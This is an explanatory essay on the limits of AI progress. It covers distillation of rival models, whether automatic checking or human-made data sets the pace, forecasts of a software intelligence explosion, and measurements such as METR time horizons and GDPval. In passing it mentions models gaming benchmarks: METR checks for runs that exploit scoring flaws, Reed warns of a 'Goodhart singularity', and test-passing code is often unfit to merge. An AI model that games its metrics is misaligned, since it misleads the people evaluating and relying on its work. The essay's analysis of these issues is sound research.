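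Companies also distil their rivals' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the agencies belong to a rival government. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judges DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimates that the other two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages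 of their training meaningfully, but he does not consider this a crucial factor.

Kevin Xu, who visited the leading Chinese developers for his newsletter Interconnected, says that some distil because they are short of good data, which supports the data view. China has no full equivalent of the American firms that pay professionals to produce training examples. Xu also expected independent companies to depend on distillation much more than developers inside large technology groups, which have data from their other businesses. That expectation now looks wrong. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic has since attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, a large technology group, more than to the other three companies combined.

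Even if every accusation is true, the argument has a gap. Distillation shows that an ability can be passed on as text, but people did not write that text. The replies a rival collects result from the leader's computing power, reinforcement learning and expert examples together, so the low cost of copying them does not show which of the three was expensive.

Fast catching up has other possible causes too:

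- **Ideas spread.** Researchers publish, talk and change employers, and a rival who knows that something works will try harder to reproduce it. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.
- **Followers have computing power of their own.** Epoch AI's weak guess is that the gap in computing between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same, which would by itself help to keep the gap in ability steady. It estimates that distillation makes a follower's computing go several times further, but probably not ten times.
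- **Tests flatter followers.** Lambert says that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

A clean measurement of distillation's effect would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS, another American think tank, estimates in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's new defences may provide a rougher test. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, they had cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If distillation is what keeps followers close to the leaders, those that relied on Claude should start to fall further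 behind. An unchanged lag would be harder to interpret, because these followers can still question other companies' models and reuse the data they already have.

### Where the two views make different predictions

Both views predict rapid progress in ordinary programming and slow progress in running a company. They differ on fields that have either automatic checking or plenty of human-made data, but not both.

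| Work | If checking sets the pace | If human-made data sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code in a new programming language that has tests but few published programs | Nearly as good as in popular languages, once a developer trains on it | Weak until many examples exist |
| Summarising news or writing recipes | Weak, since no program can score the result | Good from pretraining alone |
| Drafting a contract and negotiating one | Both slow, since both are hard to score | Drafting well ahead, since finished contracts are public and negotiations are not |

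The two views also imply different investments for a company that wants a model to handle insurance claims. The company should build an automatic grader if checking sets the pace, but record good claims handlers at work if human-made data does. On the data view, the recordings would be useful even if nobody could score the model's own attempts.

### Practice that goes beyond the human record

"If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now," von Werra writes. The most serious difficulty for his view is that reinforcement learning can make such data. AlphaZero's games were better than any that people had recorded, and no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to copy.

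Patel answers that reinforcement learning still depends on human examples, because the model must already have some chance of making a successful attempt. If that chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts will include a success only about 0.1% of the time, so the model almost never has anything to learn from. If expert demonstrations first raise the chance to one in a hundred, a thousand attempts will include about ten successes, and training can begin.

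AlphaZero needed no human demonstrations because almost every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produced useful scores from the start. Random text almost never contains a valid proof, so a language model has to start from human writing. That writing does not determine how far the model can improve through practice.

Forethought calls the best data that developers can easily draw from experts and their products the "human-quality ceiling". Developers can improve their data up to that ceiling by hiring better experts or filtering out poor work, but better data than that has to be constructed, which is harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress once but not stop it, because it is easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it, and people already build reinforcement learning environments that take models past the ceiling.

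Von Werra accepts that RL may be needed to discover an ability, after which distillation can spread it. He also says that imitation cannot teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know. Experts can write thousands of examples in which the right reply is "I don't know", but these cannot reflect which facts a particular model has learned, so the model learns to give that reply to certain kinds of question at a certain rate. Feedback on the model's own answers might reflect what it knows, provided there is a way to tell which answers are wrong. Von Werra also expects problems to stay hard where data is "impossible to verify", which partly supports the view that checking sets the pace.

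## The view that better learning methods will remove the data limit

The checking view and the data view both assume that developers will keep training models roughly as they do now. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper on data bottlenecks, does not assume this. People learn to negotiate contracts or run companies from a tiny fraction of the data that a model uses, so learning from little data is possible, and Davidson expects AI systems to work out how to do it. Scarce data would then delay progress outside mathematics and code but not limit how far it could go.

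### Davidson's argument

Davidson expects developers to scale up present methods until AI systems do AI research as well as people. A software intelligence explosion would follow, as those systems improved AI software inside a data centre and each generation sped up work on the next, while the number of chips barely changed. Companies would then use the resulting AI across the economy, where it would learn thousands of specific jobs.

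The argument depends on AI first becoming good at AI research with today's methods, which need a lot of data, and Davidson thinks a lack of data might delay this considerably. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer only a little to other tasks, so companies may have to build training material for most parts of a researcher's job, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. They are well placed to do this, though, because the work happens in their own offices and they can see what goes wrong.

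Once the explosion begins, he does not expect the amount of data to matter much. Better software can reach the same ability with less computing and less data, and a company can run a thousand experiments on the same collection of text.

Davidson then argues that the explosion will produce a way of learning real-world work from about as much data as a person needs. Developers might improve training from scratch, though he is unsure of this because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. They might also improve in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the material in front of it without any change to its parameters. Models already learn more from each example this way than they do in training, and Davidson thinks they could go much further if they stored their own internal representations as they worked, instead of a list of words.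 AI could also turn a few real records into a large amount of synthetic practice. If all of these failed, AI systems could search in parallel for a different approach.

A learning method that AI developed on digital tasks might still fail on messy ones. Davidson replies that a learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when a network trained with it does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game if it is trained from scratch. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to understand string theory. Davidson adds that evolution did not select for such transfer, whereas an AI company could aim for it, measure it and try again.

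He thinks that with such an algorithm, developers could collect the remaining real-world data within months. He guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

### The paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling

Davidson accepts that the loss of human data would slow the explosion. In his account, it starts when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. The AI systems would get there by being numerous, fast and well read, but they would still need far more data than a person to learn anything new. This weakness has little effect while they work with the transformer, which people have explained in millions of posts and programs. It would matter more once AI invented a replacement, because nobody would have written about it yet. AI systems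 might then be worse than people at using AI's own inventions. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

To teach its models a new technique, a company could have AI write many varied examples of it in use. This takes computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. The company could instead skip promising techniques that its models would handle badly, but this would also slow it down.

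The human-quality ceiling is the level of the best data that developers can easily get from experts and their work. If much of the past trend in training efficiency came from raising poor data towards this ceiling, the trend will slow when little poor data is left to improve. This is a problem for Davidson's forecast and many others, which extend the trend.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of the trend came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest computing budget, newer data reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly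 independent, so their combined effect was a reduction by a factor of about 44, and data accounted for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

Experiments with small models probably overstate data's share of the progress. Small models have little spare capacity, so clean text helps them more than it helps large models. Much research on model design has also gone into making very large training runs possible, and experiments with small models cannot measure that benefit.

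Even if data did matter most, automated researchers might be good at improving it. Ryan Greenblatt argues, and Patel and Han repeat, that automated researchers could change the data, train a model on it and see whether the model improves. But a company can filter a fixed collection of text only so far. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can replace new human writing.

Davidson expects the explosion to speed up anyway, because each step of progress would still be shorter than the one before. If the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the previous one, the steps last 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the total stays below 24 months. If the lack of human data makes every step 50% longer, they last 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and the total stays below 36. He would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

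This works only if the handicap stays about the same from step to step. If it doubled each time, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson argues that it stays the same because every new technique starts without a body of human writing about it, and that it disappears once AI can learn well without one. But the handicap might grow, because AI would depend on more and more inventions that no human has explained, while the stock of human writing stayed the same. Nobody has measured the handicap even once, so the claim that it is constant is an assumption.

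Davidson treats another obstacle as a shortage of computing power, not data. Some methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so they would contribute less during a software intelligence explosion in which computing power hardly grew. The Forethought paper concedes that this could plausibly prevent the explosion from accelerating. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) later judged the effect to be small. His judgement depends on a guess that AI companies measure their progress every few months, so that computing power grows little between measurements, and he asks the companies to publish the figures.

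### Patel's case that AI research is checkable

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel stressed how much more data models need than people. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He has not withdrawn his earlier point, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still says that current models are worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot be his video editor. But he now thinks that AI research is one of the narrow fields in which models are advancing quickly, and that progress there makes models better at everything else. He imagines models improving as much in a single year as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

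Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel, because models went from failing at school competitions to settling famous problems in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this shortcoming matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly prove conjectures in order to understand something, so a thousand proofs without a new idea would disappoint them. An AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and can use the change without knowing why it works.

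Patel's example is the transformer. Many researchers knew that attention, its core mechanism, was useful before the transformer paper appeared in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistence and wide reading might lead to many similar combinations of known ideas.

Patel also cites signs that AI already speeds up research. The evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI extensively. Anthropic reported that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

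Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, answers that these findings concern only AI research. People who forecast longer timelines usually doubt that AI's gains there will carry over to other work, which would require data that companies do not have, and METR did not study whether they do. Tadepalli also thinks the speed-up from AI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies working about 1.3 times as fast.

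Lambert, the open-model developer who doubted the importance of distillation, thinks that models will be superhuman engineers of large training runs within a few years, but that this will not make them "dramatically different in nature" (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). If so, companies could run far more experiments and still not find the data-efficient method that Davidson's conclusion depends on.

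### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Building a measure that a model cannot game requires data and practice environments. Wu thinks that turning vague aims into precise ones in this way is most of the work of making general AI, and that Patel avoids the problem by saying that AI will automate data.

Patel replies that good measures of general ability already exist:

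- **Prediction error on held-out text**, meaning text that the model did not see in training.
- **The speed at which a model masters a video game it has never seen.**
- **Whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.**
- **The number of open mathematical problems a model can solve.**

A computer can calculate prediction error, but Patel and Han could not use it to compare models trained on different collections of text. They instead used ten benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions, and somebody had to decide what those benchmarks should contain. This is a small-scale example of the difficulty Wu describes. The relativity test, by contrast, is too hard for researchers to tell which learning methods are better. A model would have to reinvent two centuries of physics and geometry to get close to the answer, so almost every method would score zero.

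Video games are the most useful item on the list because they measure sample efficiency directly and give partial credit. But players can also start again and quickly see how well an attempt went. A learning method that AI selected for its success in games could therefore learn well from fast, clear scores but poorly from a negotiation whose consequences appear a year later.

Reed, the former governance researcher who argues that most work has left no usable record, calls the likely outcome a Goodhart singularity. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. AI systems confined to a data centre would keep raising their scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to the outside world. Reed adds that the systems could not tell which of two methods of continual learning (learning on the job) was better without a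 varied set of real problems to try both on.

Patel's better answer to Wu is the breadth of the evidence. A real improvement in learning tends to show up on many unrelated measures, while a method that games one measure should fail on the others. On who will produce the data, he says that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers make without expertise in any other field. That is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but it does not cover the examples and rubrics that companies hire lawyers and bankers to write, which is the kind of work Wu has in mind.

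### Do learning methods carry over?

Davidson's three examples support his conclusion to different degrees. AlphaZero's algorithm moved between games that all have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, so its success does not show that it would suit work without these features. The transformer has a much wider range but needs a great deal of data in each field, so it shows that a general method can exist but leaves open whether one could learn from little data. Of the three, only the human brain is general and learns from little data, and evolution shaped it on a varied set of real problems, which Reed says a data centre would lack.

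The examples are also famous because they succeeded. A method that worked on only one problem would not come to mind, so a fair comparison includes all the methods researchers have tried.

Davidson's proposal has a closer parallel in meta-learning, research in which a computer searches for the learning algorithm itself. A system called DiscoRL trains game-playing agents and adjusts their learning rule. It found its released rule, Disco103, using 103 games that people had designed. An earlier system, Learned Policy Gradient, found a rule on simple tasks such as moving around a grid, and researchers transferred that rule to Atari video games. *GREMLIN* (2026), which describes both systems, examines whether random neural networks could serve as the practice games, since a computer can generate as many of them as needed. Its experiment used sixteen networks, selected beforehand.

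Learning rules can therefore carry over from one kind of game to a harder kind, but not reliably. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly, and gives this as a reason for more careful comparison of the methods used to find them. None of these experiments tested transfer from games to anything like office work.

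Patel's own example is the recent history of reasoning models, which developers first debugged on school mathematics and simple programs and which are now useful in many fields. This is the best evidence that a training method can work outside the fields where it was developed. But companies also provided expert examples and rubrics for the new fields, so the models' usefulness does not show that the method needed little data there.

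In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three AI researchers what technical reason could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, said that skills might continue to transfer poorly from simulated to real tasks, leaving models that excel at everything people put into a benchmark but disappoint elsewhere. He thinks this unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalise in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, expected people to keep running into areas where a model has worse judgement or cannot check itself well enough. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, it does not make its user a hundred times as productive.

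### Erdil's longer forecast, and what anyone could test now

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. He explained why in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). An explosion requires AI systems to get much more progress from a fixed amount of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and to keep doing so for many orders of magnitude before the gains run out. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that.

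Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence in the same period above 50%. He expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and thinks that today's inefficient use of data "will melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. This is a shorter version of Davidson's conclusion, and it does not address Erdil's doubt that progress will accelerate that much.

Some of the dispute can be tested now. Davidson suggests developing a learning method on coding and mathematics problems and then trying it on general computer use, the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government IT systems. A method that failed on these tasks would be a poor candidate for messier work. Success would show that it can transfer between very different digital tasks, though it would still have to cope with slow and ambiguous results in non-digital work.

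A developer could also measure the paradigm tax on a small scale by removing every mention of an existing technique from a model's training text, then teaching the technique from a few short write-ups and testing how well the model uses it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes isolating data's contribution to software gains and randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers. The companies with the largest models could repeat Patel and Han's comparison at a scale that would settle whether results from small models are misleading.

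Experiments cannot yet show that AI will learn real jobs from as little data as people do, because nobody has built a method for doing so. Nobody has built a model that accumulates its own internal thoughts over months of work either, so experiments cannot yet show whether that would work. People learn this efficiently, so it is possible, but we don't know how long it would take to achieve in AI.

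Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. As evidence about the data limit, the hours of practice it needs will matter more than whether it wins. An AI that mastered an unfamiliar game in an evening, as a good player might, would be strong evidence for Davidson's view, while one that needed thousands of hours for each game would have the weakness that Patel described in June.

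## How far other work lags behind mathematics and code

All three views try to explain a lag, so its size matters. A field can lag because models are worse at it today, or because they are improving at it more slowly. Suppose models are worse at drafting contracts than at programming but improve at both at the same speed. Contract drafting will then stay a fixed time behind programming. If models improve more slowly at contracts, the delay will grow every year. Most published results show only the current level, because measuring a trend requires running the same test on several generations of models.

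### Tasks that a program can score

The best-known trend comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that studied research inside Anthropic. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The staff collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and for most tasks the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Each model then tries every task six times, and reviewers look for runs that won by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve, which in a simple form is

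$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If β is 0.5, the model has a 38% chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon.

In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on them. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

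The speed of this growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths of the others were estimates, as are most of those in the November update.

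The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the two sets overlapped heavily.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, refitted the results of 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and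 Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which had one of about an hour, so some of the growth in horizons over that period came from how little difficulty rises in that range.

Models are also uneven within this checkable work, where a task's length predicts success only on average. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

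### Tasks that people judge

The November update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The grades did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

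AI performs worse on work that people must judge than on mathematics and code. It is improving at judged work, but nobody can say whether it is improving more slowly, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a number of doublings, and METR has few such tasks. The bar for the evaluation task is also unusually high, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

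METR's earlier work gives more reason to think that fields differ more in AI's level of ability than in its rate of improvement. When METR extended its method beyond software, it found similar exponential growth but different horizons in each field. It also found that agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. In a 2025 METR experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of the passing solutions they inspected ready to merge, because of faults such as missing documentation and thin testing. This is unusually clear evidence of the gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers, because the same attempts received both kinds of grade. A later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing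 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), compared the two over time by having project maintainers review code that had passed automatic tests, written by a series of models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions, so the gap had not closed by late 2025.

### Real work inside companies

AI companies have begun to measure how well their agents do the tasks employees actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

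| Human effort the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation puts these figures on METR's scale. If the typical task lies in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The October horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's tasks, and a twelvefold increase takes 13 months at METR's pace. With only two bands and two dates, the real doubling time could easily be four months or seven.

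Ramez Naam, an author and investor, found a far larger gap when he used 80% reliability instead of 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. His 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's actual horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. The curve fitted to the two bands in the table also shows slow growth, with an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October.

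The 50% horizon therefore grew more than two and a half times while the 80% horizon barely moved. One possible reason is that some requests fail whatever their length, because the employee left something out, the agent lacks access to a system, or the task is impossible. If 15% of requests are like that, a perfect agent succeeds 85% of the time, and the 80% horizon depends mainly on those requests. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his own argument. He also estimates METR horizons from Epoch AI's general index of ability instead of using direct measurements. When Epoch AI launched that index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a drift of ten points would change the estimated horizon about fourfold.

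OpenAI's success rates vary as much between technical tasks as between months. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both are engineering tasks at the same company, and engineers can measure the speed and correctness of serving code. "Mathematics and code" is therefore too broad a description of what models do well.

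Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Two of the six lead Epoch AI's general index, so a model can score at the top of that index and still fall short of the standard. One round of tests cannot show how fast the models are approaching it.

### The speed-up since reasoning models

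Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before they answer, arrived in late 2024. If that training helps checkable fields most, progress in those fields should have sped up since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures:

- **The Epoch Capabilities Index**, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
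- **METR's 50% time horizon**, on a logarithmic scale.
- **A mathematics index** that Epoch AI built from several tests of different difficulty.
- **An index from WeirdML V2**, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

Combining tests of different difficulty takes a statistical model borrowed from school examinations. For the mathematics index, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

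$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Because different models have answered overlapping sets of questions, the procedure can place them all on one scale even if no single test covers them all.

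Epoch AI then fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, added one more model and repeated the process. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. The reasoning models made a single jump ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not determine an exact rate.

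The easy stretch that Fithian found may exaggerate the jump in METR's horizons, because models crossed it around the time reasoning models appeared. It cannot explain the jump in the other two measures, which do not use human times.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted the scores best. Since a program scores the code on this test, the result is some evidence against the view that easy checking is enough. Epoch AI suggests that the reason may be the test's unusual conditions, which give models five attempts and no outside tools and which developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. That would fit Karpathy's amended view that a skill needs the companies' attention as well as a verifier. The evidence is thin, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

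The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that fields whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Epoch AI also cannot isolate the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per answer within a few months of each other.

### Professional and physical work

Scores have risen clearly on at least one test of professional work, GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, supplied tasks from their own work along with the finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared that product with a model's version, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. GPT-5 scored 39% in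 2025, GPT-5.2 71% that December, and GPT-5.4 83% in March 2026.

Equal quality does not correspond to 50% on this score. If graders call a fifth of the pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, a model exactly as good as the professionals scores 60%. By that standard the models moved from well behind to ahead in a few months, which is hard to square with a slow trend in everything but mathematics and code. But GDPval tasks come with a complete brief and the files needed, and ask for one finished product. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object that OpenAI designed the test before agents were in common use and that it is now inadequate for the leading models. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

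The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. The freelancers' median working time was about 11 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When the researchers compared agents with each other, newer ones steadily beat older ones, even though nearly all of their work failed the client's standard. The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and is a poor guide to today's agents.

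GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval at about the time the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. People graded both tests. The Remote Labor Index score is lowered by longer projects, unfamiliar file formats and an all-or-nothing standard. The gap between code and other work can therefore look small or enormous depending on which work the testers choose.

GDPx, which Kan and colleagues published in November 2026, covers eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law. The best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. The group built the test with 14 specialist companies and aimed for tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. A zero in law may therefore mean only that its specialists wrote harder tasks, and doesn't prove that models are worse at law than at chip design. Some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment are too low because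 safety filters sometimes stop the models from answering. GDPx has had only one release, so there is no trend yet.

In physical work, household robotics has both automatic checking and human examples. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long household tasks, such as tidying a room, in a realistic simulation. The simulator checks whether each object ended up where it should, and gives partial credit. The organisers also supplied 10,000 recordings of people steering the robot through the tasks, about 1,200 hours in total. The winning team, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), scored 26%.

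The result from that contest does not fit simple versions of the checking view or the data view well. Supporters of the data view can answer that 1,200 hours is tiny next to the written record of programming. Supporters of the checking view can answer that simulated robots are slow and expensive to practise with, so the task fails Karpathy's condition of efficiency. One year's contest in simulation cannot settle how quickly robots in real homes are improving.

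### Whether the gains spread

Training on checkable tasks might still improve performance on other tasks, as Toner guessed in 2025. A comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024) and the reasoning model o3 (April 2025), gives a first indication. They have similar pretraining loss, meaning that they predict ordinary text about equally well. Most of the difference must therefore come from what OpenAI did after pretraining and from o3's longer reasoning before it answers. On the same tasks, METR measured a horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3, about 24 times as long.

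From GPT-4o to o3, scores rose much more on contest mathematics than on science questions or professional tasks. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, and o3 solved 92%. Scores rose from 56% to 83% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from 12% to 34% on GDPval, where professionals judge the work. Because a score near 100% has little room to grow, these gains are easier to compare as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds rose about 80-fold on AIME and nearly fourfold on both GPQA and GDPval.

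Writing improved least. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it had people compare its answers with GPT-4o's. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for personal writing or editing.

This ordering fits the view that practice against a verifier helps checkable work most and other work somewhat, but it does not prove that skill carried over. OpenAI did not train o3 on mathematics and code alone, so o3 may have done better at professional work because it was trained on that work directly. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to control what a model practises.

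In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics spread to other fields. Among more than 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning, most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other things, such as planning, programming and following instructions. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, on mathematics only. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the versions trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. Whether gains spread therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the subject, which may be why people who look at different models disagree.

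Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta (2025) found the same contrast with code. In *SWE-RL*, they trained a Llama model to repair software, rewarding it for how closely each repair matched the one a programmer had made. The model improved on five other kinds of test, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a version trained by imitation got worse on average. The grading was automatic but relied on the public record of programmers' work, so the experiment needed both the automatic checking and the human-made data that the rival views emphasise.

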